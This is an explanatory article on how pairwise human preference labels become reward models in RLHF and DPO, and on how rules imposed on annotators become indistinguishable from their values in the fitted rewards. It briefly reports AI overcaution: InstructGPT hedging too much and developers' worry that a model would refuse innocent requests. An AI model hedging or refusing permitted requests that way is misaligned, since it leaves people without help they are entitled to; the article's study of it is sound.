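# Inferring human values from pairwise preferences when annotators are bound by rules

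## How does a choice between two answers become a reward model?

Preference learning trains AI systems on people's choices instead of on known correct answers. Usually, a person reads a question and two answers written by a language model, then marks the better one. Developers gather thousands of these choices, use them to train a second model to score any answer, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI singled out as crucial to the first ChatGPT.

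The people who choose between answers are mostly contractors following someone else's written instructions, which can forbid them to favour certain answers. A choice may therefore reflect the contractor's values, the instructions, or both, although the resulting system is often described as aligned with human values. How well anyone can infer those values from the choices depends on the arithmetic that turns choices into scores. A small case is easy to work out by hand.

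### From a prompt to a trained model

A language model trained only on web text does little except continue the text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The raw version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with unrelated text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training from the Allen Institute for AI, answered in two sentences and stopped. Developers call all such further training post-training.

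*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic method, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as annotators. They wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 was fine-tuned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The annotators also ranked the model's answers to 33,000 prompts, comparing between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, which is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number. Finally, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. No person labelled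 anything in this last stage, so the annotators' judgement could affect it only through the reward model's scores.

The idea is older than chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips from Atari games and simulated robots. A contractor needed three to five seconds per pair, and about an hour of feedback was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied comparisons to text. Its annotators received instructions and about 100 sample comparisons made by the researchers, so they had the researchers' judgement to go by as well as their own.

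### Value, preference, label, reward and rule

Suppose a user asks how much of a common painkiller to take. Answer A gives a dose with cautions, B gives general information without a dose, and C only refers the user to a doctor. An annotator sees A and B and clicks on A. People who talk about "human preferences" often conflate several things that are worth distinguishing here.

| Term | Meaning | In the painkiller case |
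|---|---|---|
| Value | What the annotator would favour on reflection, with no rule in force | People in pain should get information they can safely act on |
| Preference | The annotator's leaning between these particular answers | A is better than B |
| Label | The choice that goes into the dataset | "A chosen, B rejected" |
| Reward | The number that the reward model gives to one answer | 2 for A |
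| Rule | A limit that the organiser of the labelling imposes | "Do not favour answers that state a dose" |

Even without rules, people's preferences can differ from their values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values as separate possible targets for AI alignment. He objects to learning ethics from choices alone because people can be mistaken, so a record of what they chose does not establish what they should have chosen. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) takes a more favorable view of preferences, arguing that people construct them from their values, norms and reasons. It therefore treats preferences as informative about values and usable as a proxy for them, but not as a good final target.

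*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) draws on the philosopher Charles Taylor to define values more precisely, as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are merely means to something else. "The user should be able to act on this answer" could be a value in that sense. "No doses" is a rule, which an annotator can follow faithfully without caring about it.

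Converting preferences into rewards is also more questionable than it looks. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) argue in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that costs, rewards and preferences are different kinds of thing, which RLHF inherited from different fields. In a later lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert objects more bluntly that preferences drift, depend on framing and have many dimensions, yet the reward model reduces them to one number. The objection is fair, but developers keep doing this because it makes the optimisation possible.

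Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned InstructGPT to annotators' preferences as shaped by the instructions, by who gave them, and by the fact that the annotators were paid. They asked annotators to put helpfulness first when producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. They also found that the finished model hedged too much, and suspected this was partly because they had told annotators to reward "epistemic humility". If they were right, the model learned to hedge partly from labels that reflected a written rule but looked like any other labels.

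### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from labels to scores, somebody has to assume how scores give rise to labels. Bradley and Terry published the usual assumption in 1952, and Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, still call it the predominant approach. Every answer has a score, r, and the chance of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

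P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). It turns a gap of 0 into a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 into 0.73, a gap of 2 into 0.88 and a gap of 3 into 0.95, and it never reaches 1. Christiano and colleagues point out that Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle, since the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

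*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the element of chance in a choice from differences between annotators. Suppose each answer has a fixed true score, and each annotator adds a private bias to each score and picks the answer with the higher total. If the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a logistic distribution across annotators, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. A normal distribution instead gives a rival model that Thurstone proposed in 1927. The chance can equally come from variation within one person, who picks A on most occasions and B on some, as the painkiller annotator does.

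Let this annotator's own values be 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The house rule against stating doses would take 3 off A, but for now there is no rule. The formula then gives:

| Pair | Difference in score | Chance that the first answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.73 |
| A against C | 2 − 0 = 2 | 0.88 |
| B against C | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.73 |

The developer sees only the choices, so a reward model has to work backwards from them to the scores. It can do this using the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of a choice divided by the chance of the opposite choice. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds equal the difference in scores. For A against B, this is log(0.73 / 0.27), which is 0.99, or exactly 1 without the rounding. For B against C, it is also 1. If C's score is set to 0, B's score is 1 and A's is 2.

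We have not yet used the comparison of A with C, so it can serve as a check. Its log-odds should be 1 + 1 = 2, and the observed value is log(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 1.99. If A had beaten C only 60 times in 100, no three scores could have fit all three comparisons.

### Fitting the scores

With three answers and plenty of repeated choices, a pocket calculator is enough to work out the log-odds. In real reward modelling datasets, a given answer is usually compared with only one other answer, and only once. If A has won its only comparison with B, the observed odds are infinite and the log-odds are useless. Sun and colleagues contrast these datasets with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare language models, which has 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, with an average of over 26,000 matches per model.

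So developers do not calculate a separate score for each answer. They train a neural network that takes in the text of the prompt and the answer and puts out a score, and they rely on it to give similar scores to similar answers. The measure of how badly the network is doing on one comparison is the logistic loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is small when the network gave a high probability to the annotator's choice, and large when it gave a low one. Suppose A beats B in 73 comparisons out of 100. If the network scores the two answers equally, the average loss is 0.69. If it scores A higher by 1, the loss falls to 0.58, which is about as low as it can go, because the network then gives A a probability of about 73%, matching how often A was chosen. If it scores A higher by 2, the loss rises to 0.67, because the network now gives too low a probability to the 27 choices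 of B.

One training step works as follows. The network scores both answers in a comparison. The training algorithm then changes the network's weights a little, so that the score of the chosen answer goes up and the score of the rejected one goes down. The push is proportional to the probability that the network had given to the opposite choice. If A is ahead by 1 and the annotator picks A, the push is a mild 0.27 in A's favour, and if the annotator picks B, it is 0.73 the other way. Over 100 comparisons, 73 pushes of 0.27 balance 27 pushes of 0.73, and the gap stays where it is. (In practice a step averages over a batch of comparisons, and since all answers share the same weights, a push on A also moves answers that resemble A. That is how the network comes to score answers nobody has labelled.)

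Pukdee and colleagues prove that if some set of scores generates the choices, minimising the loss recovers the right choice probabilities for the pairs that occur in the data. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the method in a simulation. They invented an annotator with a known distribution of preferences over a range of numbers, drew about 33,000 pairs, and trained a small network on the simulated choices. The network's scores closely reproduced the distribution. Both results assume that the choices come from an underlying set of scores, which may not be true of human annotators.

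Human labels are also noisy. The InstructGPT annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every pair of answers split the annotators in the same proportion, that rate would mean a choice probability of about 0.84 for the preferred answer, not 0.73, and a score difference of roughly 1.65. Some of the noise is carelessness. People click the wrong button even when one clip is far better than the other, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random.

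### The missing zero point

Adding 10 to all three painkiller scores makes them 12, 11 and 10. A still leads B by 1 and B still leads C by 1, so the predicted probabilities and the loss on any dataset stay the same. The same holds if we subtract 50. Comparisons can therefore determine the differences between scores but not their overall level, however many we collect.

Adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt, rather than one constant across the whole dataset, doesn't change how answers to the same prompt compare. For example, one could add 10 to the score of every answer about painkillers and subtract 4 from the score of every answer about tax. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. A network that scores both kinds of prompt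 will settle on some level for each, but if annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, their choices don't determine those levels.

Developers set the zero point of the scores by convention. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to an average of zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the answers their annotators had written scored zero on average. Neither convention makes zero mean "acceptable". A score of 2 means only that this annotator tends to pick the answer over one that scores 1, and three dreadful answers could score 2, 1 and 0. Anything that raises or lowers the scores of all the answers to a prompt by the same amount does not affect the comparisons.

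The size of the gaps between scores does affect the predictions. Doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 raises the predicted chance of A beating B from 0.73 to 0.88, which the data would contradict. But the unit depends on how consistently people choose, so an annotator who cares enormously about doses but is easily distracted can produce the same gap as one who cares only mildly but chooses carefully.

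### From scores to a changed language model

Reinforcement learning puts the scores to use. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left to itself this process would drift into odd text that happens to score well, because the reward model is reliable only on the sort of answers it was trained on. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

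maximise: average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets how much this distance counts. In the ideal solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(r / β).

If the starting model gives answers A, B and C a third of the time each, then with β at 1 the trained model would give A 67% of the time, B 24% and C 9%. Lowering β to 0.5 raises A's share to 87%, making A about seven times as likely as B, even though the annotator picked B over A in more than a quarter of cases. A weak penalty thus turns a moderate leaning in the labels into a nearly fixed policy, whatever the source of the leaning. The scores' missing zero point doesn't matter here, because adding a constant to all three leaves the proportions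 unchanged.

Rafailov and colleagues saw that the same formula can be solved for the rewards, given the trained model's probabilities. Up to a constant for each prompt, an answer's reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. In the painkiller case, with β at 1, this gives 0.69 for A, −0.31 for B and −1.31 for C. All three differ from the original rewards by the same constant, so A is still 1 above B, and B is still 1 above C.

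Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), puts this expression into the logistic loss and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Each update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the change is larger when the model had ranked them in the wrong order. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat the older procedure at summarisation and single-turn dialogue. DPO is simpler, but it uses the same labels and the same Bradley-Terry assumption, so it has no information about the annotators that a reward model would lack.

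### Human comparisons in 2026

The methods described so far date from 2017 to 2023, and training has changed since then. In the September 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert treats RLHF as one part of post-training. Instruction tuning comes before it, and a growing share of the computing goes to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs a test on some code. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with a published training recipe, went through a long stage of training on checkable problems, and reward models for general preferences were used only in the last stage. More recent recipes often train several specialist models and merge their skills into one.

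Lambert also describes a shift from human to synthetic data for the labels, with language models doing much of the judging. Some comparisons need neither a human nor a model to judge them. A correct solution is preferred to an incorrect one, and if the user asked for lower-case text, a few lines of code can check which answer complies.

Developers still use human comparisons mainly for questions with no correct answer to check, such as which poem is better, which explanation is clearer, or whether a worried user should get a dose in milligrams or a referral. Human comparisons also remain part of evaluation. Arena, the company that grew out of Chatbot Arena, built its business on people comparing models and reached revenue of about $100 million a year in 2026. When AI systems do the labelling, developers generally still reduce the results to a chosen and a rejected answer and fit the same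 formula.

Companies reveal very little about how they collect human preference data. According to Lambert, very few open models come with fully open human preference data and an account of how it was collected, and the detailed instructions that a buyer and a labelling company agree on usually stay private. OpenAI published its InstructGPT instructions in 2022 but later deleted them; Lambert recovered a copy and keeps it online. Without such documents, nobody outside a company can check whether a trained model reflects what its annotators were told. Lambert also lists whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values as one of several open questions.

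## What limits are placed on annotators, and where do they enter the data?

To make a pairwise comparison, someone picks a prompt, a language model supplies two answers, and an annotator chooses between them. The organiser can impose limits at any step, and the resulting dataset seldom records what the organiser ruled out.

Suppose the house rule against stating doses now applies to the painkiller question. A company could enforce this rule, or a similar one, in several ways.

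| Step | Restriction | Effect in the painkiller case |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Ban on medical topics | Annotators never see the question |
| Answers | Filter on answers that state a dose | A disappears, and annotators compare only B with C |
| Labels | Instruction to put harmlessness above helpfulness | Annotators see A and B, and choose B |
| Labels | Forced choice with no "neither" option | An annotator who finds B and C equally useless still has to pick one |
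| Labels | Dismissal of annotators who disagree with the organiser | People who keep choosing A lose the work |

The topic ban and the answer filter are supply filters, because they remove material before annotators see it. The instruction is a label rule, which annotators apply to the answers they see.

### Which prompts occur

Most InstructGPT prompts came from customers trying OpenAI's models on a web page called the Playground. According to Ouyang and colleagues, OpenAI used at most 200 prompts per user, removed prompts containing personal details from the training data, and asked annotators to skip any whose task was very unclear. It did not exclude sensitive subjects, and annotators marked 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as sensitive.

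*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own prompts. In one task they asked the assistant for help or advice. In the other, red-teaming, they tried to make it misbehave, and Anthropic sent them suggestions, such as thanking the assistant for yesterday's tips on robbing a bank and asking for more. The first batch of data had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 from red-teaming. Later batches, which used better models, added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 from red-teaming. Almost all the red-teaming comparisons therefore use answers from the earliest model.

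In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) at Peking University sought out subjects that a cautious company might ban. They had language models write more than three quarters of their 44,600 prompts, asking for three levels of severity in each of 19 categories of harm, including drugs, violence and danger to public health.

### Which answers meet

Anthropic showed its crowdworkers two answers at each turn of a conversation. For part of the data, it had a model write several candidates, usually 16, and used a preference model trained on the first batch of comparisons to select among them. Earlier annotators' choices therefore helped determine which answers later annotators could choose between. Late in the project, Anthropic let some workers edit an answer and stored the edited version as the winner over the original. This let them favour an answer the model had not offered, though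 it affected less than 10% of the data from that phase.

Ji and colleagues generated one answer per prompt at normal settings and ten more at a higher temperature, which makes a model's wording more random. They kept answers that were well written and unlike one another, and used pattern matching to remove gibberish. These steps filtered for quality, so harmful answers could still pass.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a project by Tencent and Fudan University, used a stricter filter. Its annotators compared long research reports written by AI systems. Before they did, human reviewers and a language model removed reports with obvious factual errors, muddled citations or shallow reasoning, and kept the best two for each question. The filter was meant to produce difficult pairs, because a model learns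 little from easy ones. But because those reports were removed, the annotators' choices can't show how much they mind obvious errors.

### What organisers tell annotators to favour

The instructions excerpted in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness, but they come from the final evaluations. Annotators labeling the training data put helpfulness first. Prioritizing harmlessness in training would have required OpenAI to decide when the model should refuse, and OpenAI worried that the model would start refusing innocent requests too.

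Under an exception to the evaluation rule, annotators were to favour the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the question was not in a high-stakes area such as medical or legal advice. Suppose an annotator thinks answer A is far more helpful than C but slightly riskier. The question is about a painkiller, so the annotator should choose C. If it were about removing a wine stain, the exception would apply and the annotator should choose A. The two labels are opposite even though the annotator weighs help against risk in the same way both times.

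Anthropic was much more hands-off and mostly let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what counts as helpful or harmful, but its longer instructions still contain many rules. Workers should never reward invented facts or an assistant that claims to have a family. If a request is highly inappropriate, the assistant should politely refuse. On important or sensitive questions, it should be humbler and encourage the user to seek expert advice, which favours C in the painkiller case. Workers didn't always comply. They often preferred answers with web links that didn't work, although Anthropic had told them that lying isn't helpful.

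In red-teaming, Anthropic asked workers to choose the more harmful answer. These labels record what workers were asked to spot, and treating them as endorsements would attribute to workers the opposite of their values. Bai and colleagues thought this design made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to have people mainly choose the better answer. Researchers still use the data. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses both halves of the dataset, along with 10,000 samples from PKU-SafeRLHF.

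Ji and colleagues asked annotators two separate questions about each pair of answers instead of ranking one value above the other. Annotators said which answer was more helpful and which was more harmful, so they could record that A was both more helpful and riskier than C. For comparison, the project also collected single overall preferences, in which annotators made the trade-off themselves.

In 2026, Lv and colleagues published unusually complete guidelines for annotators, who judged reports on how well they addressed the question, and on usefulness, completeness and coherence. The researchers set no weights on these qualities because they wanted to capture how people trade one against another. But they also told annotators to resolve conflicts between qualities by putting addressing the question first, followed by usefulness, completeness and coherence. Annotators' own trade-offs would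 show in these conflicts, so to the extent that they followed this order, the data reflect the researchers' priorities.

### When neither answer will do

Suppose an annotator sees only B and C and thinks that both fail the person in pain. Lv and colleagues would make the annotator pick one. In their pilot studies, ties had clustered on borderline pairs, so they banned ties and took a majority vote of at least three people. OpenAI encouraged ties between answers of similar quality. Anthropic let workers express a stronger or weaker preference and told them to choose towards the middle of the scale when both answers had serious problems. It then dropped every comparison with the weakest preference from the dataset, including any where the worker chose it because both answers were terrible.

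Even a tie doesn't mean "neither", because comparisons have no zero point and two excellent answers can tie as easily as two bad ones. Some projects separately record how good or acceptable each answer is. OpenAI's annotators scored each answer's quality from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes such as "gives harmful advice", although the reward model learned only from the rankings. Ji and colleagues labelled every answer safe or unsafe, so their data can show that both answers in a pair were harmful.

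### Who stays on the team

OpenAI selected its annotators partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts, and OpenAI compared their flags and rankings with its own. It used 75% agreement on each as a soft cut-off. It also asked candidates for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech.

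Anthropic reviewed the roughly 20 workers who had produced about 80% of its data and kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated. It didn't select for agreement, and when it later checked, crowdworkers agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time. Anthropic also tried having workers rate each other's conversations, and those who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. Dismissing workers with low scores could therefore have removed the people who asked the hardest questions.

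Lv and colleagues hired 16 people with at least a master's degree and required each to match the researchers' labels on 80% of 20 practice pairs. They then hid more pairs with known labels in the real work, and paused and retrained anyone whose accuracy on them fell below 80%. The stated aim was to give annotators a common understanding of the criteria rather than a common taste, but someone who understands the criteria perfectly would also fail the practice test if they disagreed with the researchers on five of the 20 pairs.

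In the painkiller example, the house rule takes 3 off A, which leaves A at −1, B at 1 and C at 0. Suppose such a test has equal numbers of A–B, A–C and B–C pairs, and the organiser's labels always favour the higher-scoring option under the rule. An annotator who applies the rule will match the organiser about 78% of the time, since people's choices involve some chance. One who ignores it will match only 37% of the time. A cut-off of 75% would probably keep the first and almost certainly exclude the second. But if only one test question in ten were about doses, and the two did equally well on the others, the gap between them would shrink to about four percentage points. A general test therefore mostly screens out people who disagree with the organiser about many things, or who are careless.

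OpenAI hired a second group of annotators from the same suppliers without the screening test, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened group did. This suggests that the overall result did not depend on the screening, but InstructGPT was so much better than GPT-3 that people with quite different values could have preferred it.

### Asking for opinions or for compliance

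Organisers often leave it unclear whether they want annotators' opinions. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that organisers should decide this in advance. Under descriptive labelling, the organiser asks annotators for their own views, as in a survey. Under prescriptive labelling, the organiser writes down one view and asks everyone to apply it. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, and a social media company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

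Descriptive labels need dozens or hundreds of annotators per item to give a representative picture of opinion, and when annotators disagree, it can be difficult to tell a sincere difference of belief from a mistake. Reducing their views to a majority label discards the range of opinion the survey was meant to capture. With prescriptive labels, disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need work. If the organiser publishes the guidelines, outsiders can also read them and object to them.

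Röttger and colleagues illustrated the contrast with 60 annotators and 200 Twitter posts. One group said whether they personally found each post hateful. A second applied detailed criteria for hate speech, and a third answered the same question as the second with only a short definition. On a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), the groups scored 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15. The detailed criteria led people to label alike, while the short definition left them about as divided as people giving their own opinions. The second group's agreement is evidence that annotators can apply a stated view, but it doesn't show that they came to share it.

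No rulebook covers every case. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, draws on work by Buyl and colleagues that sorts preference labels by what the stated principles imply. Sometimes the principles all support the same answer, but in many cases they conflict or don't settle the matter, so annotators have to use their own judgement. Razeghi argues that the label records the outcome but not whether it came from the principles or the annotator. A dataset can therefore appear to follow its published principles when unrecorded judgements decided many of its labels.

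One remedy is to have annotators record which guidelines they apply. Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Let Guidelines Guide You*. Two annotators labelled sentences as subjective or objective in the usual way, while two others recorded only which of 12 guidelines applied, and the researchers converted these records into labels. The first two reported that they relied increasingly on their own criteria and consulted the guidelines mainly for hard cases. Recording guidelines made it possible to see what the second pair had relied on, but it took them about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, against 60 for the usual method. With four annotators, the study is more a demonstration than a test, but the extra time suggests why organisers rarely collect such records.

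### Three jobs an annotator might be doing

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, asks why developers should take annotators' judgements into account. He gives three possible answers, and what counts as good practice depends on which one applies. Annotators may be extending the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may be giving evidence about something, such as whether a statement is true or what a community finds offensive. Or they may have authority to decide, as a random and representative sample of the public.

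| Role | Whom to choose | A suitable question | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare them with the designers' labels or with each other | A single majority label usually suffices |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Compare annotators with each other | A single majority label usually suffices |
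| Evidence about public views | A representative group, or people who know what the public thinks | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Don't demand agreement | Keep the proportions on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative group | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Don't demand agreement | Majority rule is a starting point, subject to fairness |

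Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, and OpenAI's paper supports this by naming the researchers' own preferences as the target. He classes Anthropic's project as evidence, because Anthropic hoped that a varied crowd would show collective wisdom. That seems right about the project's main intention, but the written rules about what to reward are extension. Coyne makes a similar point about the chat channel where Anthropic discussed hard cases with its workers, which he thinks diluted their independent judgement.

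He calls this kind of mixture self-defeat, because one part of the process undermines another. Selecting annotators who agree with the designers, for example, spoils a survey of public standards. A related problem, fragmentation, arises when instructions don't make clear whose standard to apply. If annotators are told to check that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", some will apply company policy, others their own views and others what they take to be public opinion. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why annotators so often disagree. He doesn't test the idea, but it fits the low agreement that Röttger and colleagues found when annotators were given a short definition. Coyne is most concerned about misattribution, where a company presents its system as reflecting independent judgement while keeping the important choices for itself. The annotators then appear responsible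 for any harm, although the company made the decisions.

Coyne thinks authority and evidence can often go together. A jury, for example, has authority partly because it tends to reach the truth. But extension can't be combined with authority, because annotators selected and corrected to match the designers aren't independent of them.

Coyne mainly recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and setting up each one for the job it requires. A company may reasonably decide its chatbot's tone for itself, so annotators can extend its taste. Whether a medication dose is correct is a factual question that requires evidence. Coyne thinks public authority should decide whether a chatbot takes sides on a political controversy. Splitting annotation this way would cost more than collecting one overall preference, and someone would still have to decide how much each dimension counts. Coyne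 replies that a single reward already contains such a weighting, unstated. That is true, but it doesn't settle what the weights should be, and for the question of who should set them, he returns to the same three roles.

The painkiller rule affects the labels differently depending on the annotator's role. Suppose an annotator would otherwise choose A, which states a dose, but chooses B because of the rule. If the job is to extend the company's judgement, this is a good label, because the company wants a chatbot that doesn't state doses. Choosing A out of sympathy for people in pain would be an error. If the company wants to know what people value, the same label is misleading, because it doesn't reflect the annotator's own preference. If annotators are supposed to decide on the public's behalf, the rule replaces their decision with the company's. If the question is whether the dose in A is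 correct, the label is no help in answering it.

If the company split up the task, it could ask separately whether an answer states a dose, whether a pharmacist thinks the dose is right, and which answer people would want if they were in pain. The rule would apply only to the first question. Even a company that wants only to extend its own judgement has reason to separate the questions if it adopted the rule because it believed the public would prefer caution. Annotators free to choose A could have shown whether that belief was true, but if they must choose B, their labels will appear to confirm it even if it is false.

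## Can a reward model tell what people value from a rule they were told to follow?

An annotator who picks answer B because a rule excludes A produces the same label as one who thinks B is better. Economists faced this problem long before AI developers did, because they also infer people's preferences from their choices, a method called revealed preference.

### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can judge whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside it, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Bossert and Suzumura (2007), in *Social Norms and Rationality of Choice*, retell his example of a dinner guest. When the fruit basket holds one apple, she takes nothing, because good manners forbid taking the last one. When it holds two, she takes one. Going by her choices alone, she prefers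 nothing to an apple in the first case and an apple to nothing in the second. This breaks the standard consistency conditions of choice theory, but there is nothing wrong with her reasoning, because she wanted an apple and followed the same rule of manners both times.

*Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen, 1997) gives two more reasons why the act of choosing matters. First, people may care how a choice comes about, including who makes it. An annotator might happily take a dose from a chatbot but hesitate to approve one for strangers. Second, people may have to choose before they have finished weighing the options. An annotator forced to choose between B and C produces a label even if they haven't made up their mind.

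Bossert and Suzumura build norms into the theory of choice. They list every option that a norm forbids, together with the menu on which it does so, because a norm against taking the last apple still allows a guest to take one of two. In their theory, a person considers the chosen option at least as good as every other permitted option on the menu, but the choice implies nothing about the forbidden ones. When one apple is left, taking nothing is the only permitted choice, so an observer can't learn from it whether the guest likes apples. If she takes one when there are two, that choice shows that she does. The theory is still testable, because if someone's choices have already shown a permitted option to be at least as good as all the other permitted ones, that option must be among those the person would choose. But an observer needs the list of prohibitions to know which comparisons to ignore,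 and preference datasets seldom include one.

Comparisons between two answers make it especially hard to tell a value from a rule. If a rule forbids choosing A, an annotator comparing A and B has only one permitted option, like the guest offered a basket with one apple. An observer at the dinner table can at least see the guest's choices change with the size of the menu, but annotators usually face exactly two answers. *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2024) shows that choices from pairs can form an orderly ranking that still fails to explain choices from larger menus. It recounts Luce and Raiffa's example of a diner who picks chicken over steak tartare, but switches to the steak when the restaurant also offers frog legs, which suggest a good kitchen. Choices from pairs alone would not reveal this switch.

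Norms can also influence choices without deciding them. Hashidate and Yoshihara (2026), in *Normative Ceilings and Stochastic Giving*, model a selfish person who chooses partly at random how much money to give away and feels pressure from the most generous option available. In their worked example, someone with $10 can keep it all or split it equally, and picks the equal split with a probability of 0.285. If giving everything away becomes a third option, that probability rises to 0.322. The logistic formula, extended to three options, can't produce this rise, because adding an option can only make the others less likely. In an experiment by Filiz-Ozbay, Ozbay and Vu that Hashidate and Yoshihara discuss, adding an option made an existing one more likely for 42% of the 104 participants. So a norm's effect isn't always a fixed penalty on each option it disfavours, although that is the simplest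 way to model a rule.

### A rule that looks like a dislike

Under this simple model, the log-odds of a label have two parts:

log-odds of A over B = (value of A − value of B) + (rule effect on A − rule effect on B)

In the painkiller example, where the annotator values A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0, the house rule has an effect of −3 on A and none on B or C.

| Pair | Value difference | Rule effect | Log-odds | Chance that the first answer wins, without the rule | With the rule |
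|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | −3 | −2 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| A against C | 2 | −3 | −1 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| B against C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

A developer who fits a reward model to labels made under the rule gets scores of −1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. These scores reproduce all three probabilities exactly. They are also the scores of an annotator who follows no rule but dislikes answers that state a dose. The two annotators would produce the same mix of labels no matter how many comparisons they made.

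The fit is just as good with the rule as without it. With equal numbers of each comparison, the average logistic loss is 0.51 in both cases, because the rule only rearranges the gaps. A leads B by 1 and C by 2 without the rule, while B leads C by 1 and A by 2 with it. A developer who checked how well the reward model predicted new labels from the same annotators would find nothing wrong.

The rule does change the chatbot's answers. Training on scores from labels made under the rule cuts A's share from 67% to 9%, with the same starting model as before and the penalty weight β still at 1.

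A milder rule can make the annotator look indifferent. If the rule subtracted only 1 from A, A and B would each win half the time, and a reward model would score them equally even though the annotator values A more.

### Adding up the log-odds around a cycle

A good fit doesn't rule out a hidden rule, so it would help to know which influences on annotators would spoil the fit. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an exact condition based on cycles, which are series of comparisons that return to where they started, such as A with B, B with C, and C with A. Scores that reproduce the labels exist if and only if the log-odds of the first-named answer over the second add up to zero around every cycle.

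If the log-odds come from scores, they add up to zero around any cycle, because each answer's score is added once and subtracted once. The converse also holds. A developer can set C's score to zero and find any other answer's score by adding up the log-odds along a chain of comparisons from that answer to C. If every cycle adds up to zero, all such chains give the same score.

Without the house rule, the total for the painkiller answers is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. With it, the total is −2 + 1 + 1 = 0. The rule passes the test because it attaches to an answer, so it cancels just as the answer's value does. Xing proves this for any influence that adds a fixed amount to each answer, and gives tastes for familiar formats and concise answers as examples. Such influences become part of the fitted reward, and they reverse the order of a pair whenever they outweigh the value difference. Xing doesn't discuss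 rules imposed by an employer, but a fixed penalty on answers that state a dose has the same form.

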